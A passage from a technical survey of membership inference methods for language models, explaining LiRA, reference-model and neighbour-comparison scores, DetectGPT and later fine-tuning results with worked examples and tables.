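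| Full LiRA | 8.4% | 1.4% |

A method that guessed at random would catch 0.1%. On the language model, LiRA's extra machinery raised the share by only 0.3 percentage points.

### What the reference model must and must not have seen

LiRA's calibration requires tens or hundreds of models, and training even one large modern model can be prohibitively expensive, as Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) note in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*. One set of reference models can serve many candidate texts, but each new target with different training data may need a new set. Watson and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute for people who have the target's weights. They train a copy of the target further on other data until it partly forgets its original examples, then use the copy as the reference. On CIFAR-10 this gave an AUC of 0.708, about halfway between the AUCs from the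 raw loss and from a reference model trained from scratch.

Most people who test a large language model instead use a public model as the reference. They must assume that the reference was trained on similar data but not on the text being tested. The invented numbers below show what happens when this assumption is wrong. The target's losses on texts A and B are still 2.1 and 3.6 nats, and only B is a member.

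| Reference model | Its loss on A | Its loss on B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Equally worse on every text | 2.6 | 4.4 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Weak, especially on facts in A | 2.9 | 4.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Unfamiliar with A's subject | 3.0 | 3.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Trained on B | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

A reference model whose loss is higher by the same amount on every text leaves the order intact, though a threshold chosen for a better model would now flag both texts. Real weak models are worse on some texts than on others. If A is easy for the target because it repeats widely known facts, a small model that never learned those facts will have a much higher loss on it, and A will look memorised. A reference model trained on another subject causes the same error for texts on the target's special subject, which all look like members whether or not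 the target trained on them. If the reference model has trained on B, its own loss on B has fallen too, and the subtraction removes the drop in loss it was meant to reveal.

Carlini and colleagues tested some of these conditions on image classifiers. LiRA worked just as well when the reference models' training images did not overlap with the target's. When the reference models had trained on images of the same kinds of objects from a different collection, LiRA caught fewer members at low false-positive rates, yet its AUC was much higher, which they left unexplained. Architecture mattered less. Using a somewhat smaller or larger reference network lowered the share of members caught at 0.1% false positives from 5% to 4%. For language models, *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) later measured how the quality of the reference model affected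 results on GPT-2.

For pretraining data, the hardest condition to meet is that the reference model has not trained on the text. Public language models are trained on many of the same web pages, so a page in one model's training data is often in the others' too.

### LiRA on models that overfit less

According to Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, the classifiers in the original LiRA experiments were unusually easy targets. In 2026 they repeated the attack on image and tabular classifiers, using 256 reference models. Their baseline CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with the original recipe, had a test loss 71 times its training loss, though its accuracy was only about six percentage points lower on new images. They then trained classifiers with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the training images. A third version also started from a model already trained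 on a large general image collection.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on new images | Test loss ÷ training loss | Members caught at 0.1% false positives | AUC | Precision when 10% are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 0.765 | 99.5% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 0.658 | 90.9% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 0.566 | 70.8% |

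The precision figures are for a stricter threshold, which the researchers set using only their own models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. As the classifiers improved, LiRA identified fewer members and its positive guesses became less reliable. The offline version's AUC fell to about 0.5 on both improved classifiers. Sharing a variance between examples now worked better than using a separate one for each, identifying 3.5% of members instead of 2.7% on the classifier with less overfitting.

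Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues also ran the procedure 12 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. At the strict threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. Its ranking of images from most to least vulnerable was steadier, with an average correlation of about 0.83 between runs. A flag from a single run is therefore weak evidence that an image is especially vulnerable, even if the flag is correct for the model in that run.

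The reason for this decline probably applies to language models too, although the percentages themselves do not. LiRA distinguishes the scores of models that trained on an example from the scores of models that did not, and the less the models overfit, the more these two distributions overlap. Like GPT-2, large language models usually overfit little during pretraining.

### Counting short stretches instead of averaging

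The reference score suits fine-tuning better, because the original model is a convenient reference. It has the same architecture and most of the same knowledge, but was not trained on the fine-tuning data. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, studied this case with Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. In their main analysis, they fine-tuned it for three epochs on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of the teaching site Khan Academy, then compared the original and fine-tuned models' losses on millions of individual tokens.

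Fine-tuning lowered the average loss by 0.393 nats per token on the training lessons and by 0.331 on held-out ones. Most of the drop therefore came from learning what such lessons are like in general, and the average membership effect was only about 0.06 nats. This is a mild case of the problem with using a reference model unfamiliar with the subject. A model fine-tuned on other lessons from the same source would have been a better reference, but it would have required additional training.

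The largest falls were on technical terms that occur throughout the lessons, and they were about equally common in members and non-members. A few such tokens can dominate a text's average. Chen and colleagues therefore slide a short window along the text, add up each model's loss within it, and count one vote for membership whenever the target's total is lower:

T(w) = share of windows of w tokens in which the target's loss is below the reference's

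The final score averages T(w) over several window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens. A high score suggests a member, the reverse of the other scores here.

Suppose a non-member text has five tokens, and the target's loss minus the reference's is +0.1, +0.1, −3.0, +0.1 and +0.1. The third token, a technical term, pulls the average down to −0.52. A member with −0.2 on every token averages only −0.2, so the reference score wrongly ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member. If each window of two adjacent tokens instead votes for membership when its average is negative, the non-member gets two votes out of four and the member gets all four.

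| Score on the Khan Academy lessons | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.568 | 1.7% |
| Reference score | 0.692 | 4.5% |
| Window votes | 0.837 | 14.6% |

Over six sets of synthetic text, including these lessons, the window method had an average AUC of 0.826. The best earlier method, which divides the target's loss by the reference's instead of subtracting, averaged 0.754. Chen and colleagues put the window method's average at 0.839 when they include five sets of real-world text. The best single window was three or four tokens long. With windows of 32 tokens, the AUC on the Khan Academy lessons fell to 0.702, about the same as with the ordinary reference score.

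The improvement probably comes more from voting than from finding memorised passages. Averaging the windows' totals instead of counting votes would give almost the same result as the ordinary average, since nearly every token appears in the same number of windows. Chen and colleagues also found that the tokens with the most extreme changes were scattered through the texts almost at random rather than grouped into phrases. Members and non-members differed most clearly on tokens that fine-tuning had made harder to predict, where loss rose slightly less in members. Voting can capture many such small differences without letting a few large ones outweigh them.

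The method still outperformed the others with a mismatched reference model. But all these results come from models fine-tuned on small datasets, with texts of at least 512 tokens. Pretraining starts from random weights, so it has no equivalent of the original model. The nearest substitute would be a copy saved during training, before the model reached the text, but few developers release such copies.

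## 2023: Subtracting the loss of slightly altered texts

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* that a reference model works well only if it has learned from text much like the target's training data, and an outsider rarely has such text. Where privacy matters most, as in medicine, there may be no good public data to train on. Their own target model for tweets had 150,000 training examples, but the two outside collections they found for training reference models held only 20,000 and 25,000 tweets, about mental health and offensive language.

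Their alternative compares the target model's loss on a text with its average loss on neighbours, which are copies of the text with one word replaced. Since the same model scores the text and its neighbours, its general skill and knowledge of the subject should affect both losses about equally. Comparing a text with its lowercased copy used the same idea, but lowercasing altered every capital letter at once.

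The method clearly beat plain loss in its first tests, on fine-tuned GPT-2 models. It has done worse in tests on recent models with carefully matched members and non-members. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.59 for neighbour comparison and 0.65 for perplexity alone.

### Making the neighbours

A good neighbour is a text the writer could just as well have written. Paraphrasing tools and style-transfer models tend to rearrange sentences, which can make a text easier or harder to predict, so Mattern and colleagues replaced single words instead. They used a small version of BERT, a masked language model, to generate the replacements.

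When BERT fills in a hidden word, it can use only the rest of the sentence, so its replacement may change the meaning. Given "The movie was" followed by a gap, it may propose "bad" where the writer put "great". If the word is left visible, BERT gives it about 99.99% of the probability and ranks the alternatives unreliably, as Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2019) found in *BERT-based Lexical Substitution*.

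Zhou and colleagues partly hide the word, a method that Mattern and colleagues adopted. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and dropout sets a random share of those numbers to zero. BERT must then combine the remaining information about the word with the context. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a sentence about wine that is "too strong to drink". When "strong" was fully hidden, BERT's suggestions included "hot", "thick" and "sweet". When it was visible, they included "stronger" and "strongly". When it was partly hidden, they were "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard".

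Zhou and colleagues found that dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4 improved the suggestions, and they used 0.3. Mattern and colleagues used 0.7, which is much closer to hiding the word completely. Zhou and colleagues also checked how much each replacement changed BERT's representation of the whole sentence. Without that check, the share of top suggestions that matched a human annotator's fell from 51% to 13% on one test set. Mattern and colleagues describe no such check, so some of their neighbours probably differ in meaning from the original.

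Changing the meaning of a text distorts the comparison only if it makes the text harder or easier to predict. Replacing "great" with "bad" in "The movie was great" gives an equally ordinary sentence. But if the next sentence is "I loved every minute", the replacement makes that sentence more surprising, which raises the neighbour's loss whether or not the original text was in the training data.

To choose among the possible replacements, Mattern and colleagues give each one a swap score. For an original word w and a replacement w′, it is

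swap score = p(w′) / (1 − p(w))

where both probabilities come from BERT with w blurred. The denominator is the total probability of all words other than the original, so the swap score is the replacement's share of what is left. Dividing by it doesn't change the order of the candidates for any one word. It does matter when candidates for different words compete, as these invented probabilities for "The movie was great" show.

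| Original word | Its probability | Replacement | Its probability | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.60 | good | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| great | 0.60 | fantastic | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| movie | 0.95 | film | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The swap score ranks "film" first, even though "good" is more probable, because BERT gives little probability to any other replacement for "movie". The method takes the 100 highest-scoring changes anywhere in the text and makes one neighbour from each, so some words may change in several neighbours and others in none.

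A drawback of the division is that it also favours replacing words that could hardly have been different. In a text about the United States, BERT might give "States" a probability of 0.998 and "Kingdom" 0.001. The swap score for "Kingdom" is then 0.5, higher than for "good", although the rest of the text makes little sense after the change.

### The neighbour score and its threshold

The neighbour score is the target model's loss on the text minus its average loss on the n neighbours:

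neighbour score = L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x′_i)

The guesser calls the text a member if the score falls below a threshold. With 100 neighbours, computing the score requires the token probabilities of 101 texts and a public copy of BERT, but no training. Mattern and colleagues chose thresholds that wrongly flagged a fixed share of non-members, such as 1%. To set a threshold this way, a real guesser would also need comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data.

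Suppose the neighbours of text A have an average loss of 2.25 nats and those of text B an average of 3.95. The target's losses on A and B are still 2.1 and 3.6, and only B is a member. A scores −0.15 and B scores −0.35. A threshold of −0.25 classifies both correctly, but a threshold of 0 would wrongly flag A as a member too.

Text A scores below zero even though the model never trained on it, because its writer chose words that suited the context and BERT's replacements usually fit slightly less well. A negative score alone is therefore not a sign of membership, and the threshold has to lie below the scores non-members typically get.

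The threshold may also have to depend on the length of the text. Replacing a word changes the probability of that word and of the tokens after it, but the score averages the change over the whole text. If a replacement adds 3 nats to the total loss, it adds 0.15 nats per token to a text of 20 tokens and only 0.006 to a text of 500. Scores as large as A's and B's are plausible for a tweet but not for a long article, so a threshold set on tweets would not suit articles.

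### What has to be true of the neighbours

The score can be split into a part that depends on membership and a part that does not. Let D be the difficulty of the text, and D′ the average loss that its neighbours would have under a twin of the model that never trained on the text. Let m be the membership effect, and s the amount by which training on the text also lowered the average loss on its neighbours. Then

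neighbour score = (D − D′) − (m − s)

For a non-member, m and s are both zero. For a member, the score isolates the membership effect only if D equals D′ and s is zero. Mattern and colleagues state the first condition and also assume that the neighbours are non-members. They imply the condition on s by using the neighbours' loss to estimate what the original's loss would have been without training on it.

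The method assumes that the neighbours are not in the training data. This usually holds for a long paragraph, since changing one word rarely produces a text that someone has published. It is less reliable for short, formulaic texts. A railway company may well have posted both "The train to Leeds is late" and "The train to York is late". If the model trained on a neighbour, its loss on that neighbour is lower, which raises the score and can cause the test to miss a text that was in the training data, though one such neighbour among 100 makes little difference.

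Neighbour comparison assumes that, in ordinary text, the neighbours are as likely as the original. Mattern and colleagues argue that texts with the same meaning and grammar should have similar likelihoods "under any textual probability distribution", but real texts depart from this in both directions. If a writer chose an unusual word, BERT's more conventional replacement may lower the loss and make the score positive. If the word belongs to a fixed phrase, any replacement will raise the loss.

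As with a reference model, differences between D and D′ make the test less accurate only if they vary from text to text. The formula for the AUC is also the same, with τ as the standard deviation of D − D′ and δ as the part of the membership effect that remains after subtraction. If τ is 0.1 nats, an effect of 0.2 nats gives an AUC of 0.92. Banaei and colleagues' average effect of 0.022 nats would give 0.56, even if subtracting the neighbours' loss removed none of it.

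The comparison assumes that training on a text does not lower the loss on its neighbours. This is the least plausible condition, because two texts that differ by one word are likely to have very similar gradients, so training on one should make the other more predictable too. Subtracting the neighbours' loss then removes the part of the membership effect that they share with the original. A reference model that never trained on the text avoids this problem.

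Two explanations fit the numbers for text B, which has a difficulty of 3.9 nats and a membership effect of 0.3. If training on B left its neighbours unaffected, they were 0.05 nats harder than B to begin with, and the score of −0.35 includes the full effect. It is also possible that the neighbours would have had an average loss of 4.05, and training on B lowered it to 3.95. They were then 0.15 nats harder than B, the same difference as for A, and a third of the membership effect is missing from the score. A guesser who sees only the two losses cannot tell which explanation is true.

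### Can a low score have another cause?

Mattern and colleagues infer that a text whose loss is substantially below that of its neighbours must be a member, because the gap can "only be a result of overfitting". This would follow if every text were exactly as difficult as its neighbours, but D − D′ can be strongly negative for a non-member too.

A letter written yesterday might quote "Mary had a little lamb". After the first four words, a model might give "lamb" a probability of 0.9 and "sheep" a probability of 0.001. A neighbour with "sheep" would then have a total loss 6.8 nats higher from that word alone. In a letter of 20 tokens, this is 0.34 nats per token, almost all of B's score. The model has probably memorised the rhyme from many other copies, but it has never trained on the letter. The neighbour score would fall by the full 0.34 only if all the replacements raised the loss by a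 similar amount, but a few such neighbours could still push a borderline text below the threshold.

Factual statements and repeated names cause the same error. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in a sentence about the capital of France makes the sentence less predictable to any model that has learned the fact. If a report mentions Smith four times, changing one mention to Jones introduces a name that is unlikely in that context. A non-member that repeats most of a published article may also score low because the model trained on the article.

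A low neighbour score is therefore evidence that the model assigns a higher probability to a text's exact wording than to the alternatives BERT proposed. Training on the text is one possible reason. The comparison removes much of the difficulty due to topic and general style, which the original and altered texts share, but not the difficulty due to the particular words changed.

### Curvature around a text

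*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the same subtraction to detect text written by a language model, and gives it a geometric interpretation. If texts are points in a landscape, with similar texts close together and height representing loss, the neighbour score measures whether a text lies in a valley, where the loss is lower than at nearby points.

Suppose a text has a loss of 3.6 nats and its two neighbours have losses of 3.9 and 4.0. The neighbours' average is 3.95, so the text's score is −0.35. If the neighbours instead have losses of 3.4 and 3.8, the text lies on an even slope, the average is 3.6 and the score is 0. The text's loss is the same in both cases, but it is a local minimum only in the first.

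The mathematics is simplest if texts are treated as points in a continuous space. Let z be a small random step away from text x. A second-order expansion gives

L(x + z) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · z + ½ zᵀHz

Here the gradient ∇L(x) and the matrix of second derivatives H, called the Hessian, describe how the loss changes when the text changes, not when the model's weights do. If the steps average to zero and have variance σ² in every direction, independently of each other, the gradient term cancels on average, leaving

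L(x) − E[L(x + z)] ≈ −(σ²/2) tr(H)

where E denotes the average over random steps and tr(H) is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. This sum measures the total upward curvature of the loss around the text. The more steeply the loss rises on average, the more negative the score. Mitchell and colleagues work with log-probability instead of loss, which turns the valleys into peaks and reverses the sign.

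Comparing a text's loss with that of its neighbours can reveal membership only if training puts its texts in valleys of the loss. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it does, because training to maximise the likelihood of texts tends to place them near local peaks of likelihood. This argument assumes that likelihood has derivatives with respect to the text, so it too depends on treating text as continuous.

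Real text is discrete, with no point halfway between "great" and "good", so the loss has no derivative in that direction, and replacing a word may be far too large a step for a second-order approximation. A replacement also has no opposite that would cancel the gradient term, and BERT's 100 highest-ranked replacements are not random steps that average to zero. They may, for example, favour more common words or disrupt fixed phrases. A text can then have a negative score because the replacements all move up the same slope of the loss, even if the text is not at a local minimum.

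Mitchell and colleagues deal with this by imagining a hidden space of meanings, in which a small step corresponds to a sensible edit. A masked language model is supposed to take such a step and turn the result back into words. Two of their findings on detecting machine-written text are consistent with this. Detection improved with larger masked models, which presumably propose more sensible edits, and it was poor when the replacement words were drawn at random from the vocabulary. Random words would make almost any text less likely, whether a person or a machine wrote it. These results support using natural replacements, but they don't establish that the score literally measures curvature, and for membership inference the expansion is best read as an analogy.

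### DetectGPT and machine-written text

DetectGPT starts from the hypothesis that a model's own output lies near peaks of its probability. Small edits to such a passage should usually make it less likely, while edits to human writing may make it more or less likely. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Hide random two-word stretches of the passage until about 15% of its words are hidden.
2. Have T5, another model that can fill gaps, write replacements. Repeat this to produce about 100 altered versions.
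3. Subtract the average log-probability of the altered versions from that of the original.
4. Divide the difference by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities, and call the passage machine-written if the result is above a threshold.

Without the final division, DetectGPT's score is the neighbour score with the sign reversed and different neighbours. The division typically added about 0.02 to the AUC. On news articles, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97 across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 for a threshold on log-probability alone. Before the division, the threshold that best separated human from machine text was slightly below 0.1, which is a further reason not to expect ordinary writing to score exactly zero.

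Altering and rescoring a passage 100 times is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) instead compares each token with alternatives at the same position, given the original preceding text.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the neighbour score and DetectGPT on recognising members of the training data and on recognising machine-written text. They gave both methods the same neighbours, made by hiding 30% of the words and filling them in with T5, and got identical results. The score was much better at recognising machine-written text. Its AUC for membership in the training data of Pythia models was between 0.51 and 0.58 on Wikipedia articles, web pages and biomedical papers. Its AUC for telling the output of GPT-2 XL from human writing was between 0.83 and 0.95 on abstracts, books, news and poetry. Some models were harder to detect.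 For MPT-30B-Chat, a model tuned for conversation, the range was 0.58 to 0.73 on the same four kinds of text. These tests did not use Mattern and colleagues' one-word replacements, but the subtraction is the same.

Koike and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the overlap. They prove that, in an idealised case, the best test for both tasks is the ratio

p_model(x) / p_human(x)

where p_human(x) is the probability of the text in human writing as a whole. The neighbours' average likelihood serves as a substitute for the denominator, which nobody can compute. For membership inference, the proof assumes a model that reproduces the frequencies of its training texts exactly. Such a model would give every text outside its training data a probability of zero, which would make membership inference trivial. The proof explains why the two tasks resemble each other more than it explains how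 well either can work on a real model.

A passage that a model has just composed can have a low neighbour score even if it is entirely new, because the model generated the wording. The score does not distinguish between wording the model learned from the text and wording it would have produced anyway.

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) showed in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that other scores based on likelihood have the same weakness. They took members and non-members from Wikipedia for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), then replaced the non-members with continuations written by language models. Plain loss had an AUC of 0.66 with the human-written non-members but 0.24 with GPT-Neo's own continuations, which means the continuations usually had lower loss than the real members. The AUC was also below 0.5 with continuations by Llama 3.1 (0.20) and GPT-3.5 (0.39). Naseh and Mireshghallah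 did not test the neighbour score, though they noted its similarity to DetectGPT.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Developers now train models on some machine-written text. If a test compares machine-written members of the training data with human-written non-members, a score may do well because it detects the machine's style. In the search of GPT-2's output, many candidates would probably have had low neighbour scores whether GPT-2 had copied them from its training data or composed them itself.

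## 2023: Results of the neighbour comparison on fine-tuned GPT-2

Mattern and colleagues tested the neighbour score on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on 60,000 news summaries, another on 150,000 tweets and a third on 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts. For each copy they took an equal number of non-members from the same source, so members and non-members should have been about equally difficult.

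Fine-tuning made the models much better at predicting new texts of the same kind. Perplexity on held-out news fell from 56.8 to 30.0, a drop in loss of 0.64 nats per token, and on held-out tweets from 200.3 to 84.7, a drop of 0.86. The models had not trained on these texts, so the drops are not a membership effect. Mattern and colleagues do not report the loss on members or the number of epochs, so the size of the membership effect in their models is unknown.

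They made 100 neighbours for each text, with one word changed in each, and compared the neighbour score with plain loss and with the reference score. For the reference score they used three kinds of reference model:

- **Untuned:** GPT-2 before fine-tuning, which anyone can download.
- **Similar data:** GPT-2 fine-tuned on texts from elsewhere. For news, these were 60,000 summaries from other categories of the same collection (set 1) or from a different collection (set 2). For tweets, they were the small collections about mental health (set 1) and offensive language (set 2). There was no such model for Wikipedia.
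- **Oracle:** GPT-2 fine-tuned on further texts from the target's own source, as many as the target had.

Mattern and colleagues trained each of the fine-tuned reference models for several epochs and kept the version that worked best for membership inference. A real attacker could not choose this way without already knowing whether some of the texts were in the training data, so the results for these models somewhat overstate how well they would work in practice.

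### Detection rates

The last three columns of the table give the share of members caught at 1% false positives.

| Score | AUC, news | AUC, tweets | AUC, Wikipedia | Caught, news | Caught, tweets | Caught, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| Neighbour score | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| Reference score, untuned | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% |
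| Reference score, similar data (set 1) | 0.78 | 0.81 | – | 4.91% | 6.49% | – |
| Reference score, similar data (set 2) | 0.75 | 0.77 | – | 4.76% | 6.61% | – |
| Reference score, oracle | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% |

The neighbour score beat plain loss on all three kinds of text. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught more than twice as many members but still missed more than nine in ten. The Wikipedia results are the weakest, although the oracle's AUC of 0.90 shows that training left a clear trace there too. This may be because a hundred one-word changes cover less of a long excerpt than of a tweet.

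The oracle's high AUC also overstates how useful it was for identifying individual texts. If member and non-member scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.94 would mean catching about 45% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On news the oracle caught 18.9%, so more non-members than expected must have had very low scores.

### Do neighbours beat reference models?

According to the paper's abstract, neighbour comparison clearly outperforms reference models trained with imperfect knowledge of the target's data. The results at 1% false positives support this, though the margin on tweets is small (7.35% against 6.61%). In AUC, however, the reference model trained on tweets about mental health beat neighbour comparison on tweets (0.81 against 0.77), even though it had learned from only 20,000 tweets, less than a seventh as many as the target. On news the two methods had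 almost the same AUC.

The abstract also calls the method competitive with the oracle. This is true only at very low false-positive rates, and not always there.

| Members caught | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour score, 0.1% false positives | 1.73% | 1.43% | 0.27% |
| Oracle, 0.1% false positives | 3.76% | 1.59% | 3.70% |
| Neighbour score, 0.01% false positives | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.10% |
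| Oracle, 0.01% false positives | 0.16% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

The neighbour score is clearly ahead only on news at a 0.01% false-positive rate. At that rate, just six of the 60,000 non-member texts are false positives. The threshold depends entirely on those six, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.02%. The paper gives no error bars.

The oracle's results on news suggest that a few odd texts decided the comparison. It caught about 2,260 members when allowed 60 false positives, or 38 per false positive, but only 96 when allowed six, or 16 per false positive. The lowest scores were therefore less reliable evidence of membership than slightly higher ones, when they should be the most reliable. The odd texts might be near-copies of training texts, since many outlets carry the same agency stories, but Mattern and colleagues did not examine them.

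### How many flags would be right

On news, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate flagged about 4,970 of the 60,000 members and 600 of the 60,000 non-members. This gives a precision of 89%, which depends on half the texts being members. In a pool of 10,000 texts with only 100 members, the same threshold would flag about 8 members and 99 non-members, for a precision of about 8%. In that pool, the oracle would reach about 16% and plain loss about 3%.

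A stricter threshold improves precision but identifies very few members. In a pool of a million texts, 1% of them members, a threshold with a 0.01% false positive rate would make the neighbour score correctly flag 29 of the 10,000 members and wrongly flag 99 other texts, a precision of about 23%.

### How good must the reference model be?

Mattern and colleagues also tested how much the reference score depends on the quality of the reference model. They trained the oracle reference model for varying numbers of epochs and compared each version's perplexity on held-out texts with its success at identifying members. Success peaked when the reference model's perplexity was about the same as the target model's, which was 30.0 on news, 84.7 on tweets and 55.6 on Wikipedia. The reference score outperformed the neighbour score only when the two models' perplexities were almost equal.

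A partly trained reference model probably does badly because, like other weak reference models, it is further behind the target model on some texts than on others.

A model with the same perplexity as the target may still be a poor reference, because perplexity is an average and two models with the same average can assign high loss to different texts. All the reference models in this test were trained on data from the same source as the target's, so the test can't show whether a model with the same perplexity but other training data would work as well.

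### The number of neighbours and of changed words

More neighbours gave better results. These are the shares of members caught at 1% false positives:

| Neighbours | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2.98% | 4.57% | 6.65% | 8.19% | 8.29% |
| Tweets | 3.93% | 4.88% | 6.21% | 6.63% | 7.35% |
| Wikipedia | 1.57% | 1.81% | 2.02% | 2.17% | 2.32% |

With five neighbours, the method did worse on news than plain loss, which caught 3.50%. An average over five neighbours depends heavily on which words happened to change. Mattern and colleagues had thought a few highly ranked neighbours might work better than many, because BERT's best suggestions should fit the text most naturally. Instead, more neighbours worked better, although on news, going from 50 to 100 added almost nothing and doubled the computation.

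Changing more than one word in each neighbour made the results worse. On news, the share of members caught fell from 8.29% with one changed word to 4.09% with two and 4.18% with three. On tweets it fell from 7.35% to 4.86% and 4.37%, and on Wikipedia from 2.32% to 1.76% and 1.44%. This is probably because a text with several replacements is less natural, so its loss is a poorer estimate of the original's difficulty.

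But the way the method chooses neighbours may also have contributed. It ranks every combination of replacements by their total swap score and keeps the top 100. Fifteen replacements can form 105 different pairs, and ten can form 120 different triples. A hundred neighbours with two changes each may therefore reuse a few replacements many times, which would make their average nearly as unreliable as an average over 10 or 25 one-word neighbours. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

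### Training with differential privacy

Differentially private training limits how much any single text can change the model, by capping the size of each text's gradient and adding random noise. A smaller value of the parameter ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Mattern and colleagues used this method to train GPT-2 on the news summaries. At a 1% false positive rate, where random guessing would catch 1% of members, the neighbour score caught 8.29% without the protection, 1.52% with ε = 10 and 1.29% with ε = 5.

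Differential privacy did not guarantee this measured result. It ensures that the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus a tiny constant. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so at a 1% false-positive rate the bound is above 100% and rules out nothing. The same is true with ε = 5. The paper also doesn't report perplexity for the private models, which may have leaked less partly because they had learned less.

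A better score can still find members in a model trained with differential privacy. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, fine-tuned a reference model on text generated by the target, then compared how sharply the loss rose around a text in the two models. On Meta's LLaMA-7B, this score had an average AUC of 0.93 without differential privacy and 0.77 with ε = 15. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that every method they tried performed close to chance with ε = 10. Their model was smaller, and they trained only a small set of added weights, which also limits memorisation.

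### Later tests on fine-tuned models

Other researchers have since compared the neighbour score with plain loss on many more fine-tuned models, and the improvement has mostly disappeared. *Win-k* (Arkhmammadova, Madadi Tamar and Gursoy, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, on eight models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters.

| Test | Loss, range of AUC | Neighbour score, range of AUC | Cases where neighbours had the higher AUC |
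|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues | 0.52–0.64 | 0.62–0.79 | 3 of 3 |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.53–0.63 | 0.55–0.65 | 8 of 12 |
| Arkhmammadova and colleagues | 0.59–0.99 | 0.57–0.91 | 0 of 24 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.70–0.93 | 0.53–0.67 | 0 of 9 |

Neighbour comparison helped mainly where plain loss was poor at identifying members. If training has lowered the loss on members so much that loss alone has an AUC of 0.9, subtracting the neighbours' loss adds more error than it removes. Watson and colleagues found a similar effect with a reference model on their most overfitted image classifier.

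This can't be the whole explanation, because in one of Arkhmammadova and colleagues' cases loss had an AUC of only 0.594 and the neighbour score still did worse, at 0.579. Their texts were only 32 tokens long, and each team wrote or adapted its own version of the method.

Fu and colleagues also did not reproduce the neighbour score's advantage over an untuned reference model. They used two of the same sources, AG News and Wikipedia, and a third, the news collection XSum. The untuned reference had the higher AUC in all 12 of their cases. On GPT-2, it identified between 9% and 14% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with about 3% to 4% for the neighbour score.

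The untuned model can reveal even more if the guesser looks at individual tokens. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used only the tokens that the fine-tuned model failed to rank first. Training raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so the rise is proportional to 0.05 for a token with a probability of 0.95 and to 0.9 for one with a probability of 0.1. At each of the chosen tokens, they computed how far fine-tuning had raised or lowered the log-probability, then divided the total of the rises by the total of the falls. With changes of +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1, the result is 3, and it would still be 3 if every change were ten times as large. This puts texts with volatile predictions on the same scale as texts with steadier ones. A single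 large change can still dominate the result. Adding a change of +2 to this example would raise it from 3 to 23.

On GPT-2 fine-tuned for three epochs on 10,000 passages of AG News, this score had an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.773 for the ordinary reference score. It identified 39.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2023 experiment, which used different fine-tuning, but they show that much of the evidence can be lost when scores are averaged over all tokens.

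### Why fine-tuned models are easy targets

In the 2023 experiment, each news summary was one of only 60,000 fine-tuning texts. With so small a dataset, each new pass returns to the same text before training on many others can undo its effect. Ilić and colleagues measured the effect of repeated passes on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, using a small set of news articles. The AUC of their score rose from 0.895 after one epoch to 0.957 after three, and the share of members detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 54% to 90%.

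They also varied the size of the dataset, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and passages from Wikipedia.

| Training passages | Loss | Reference score, untuned | Score on wrongly predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

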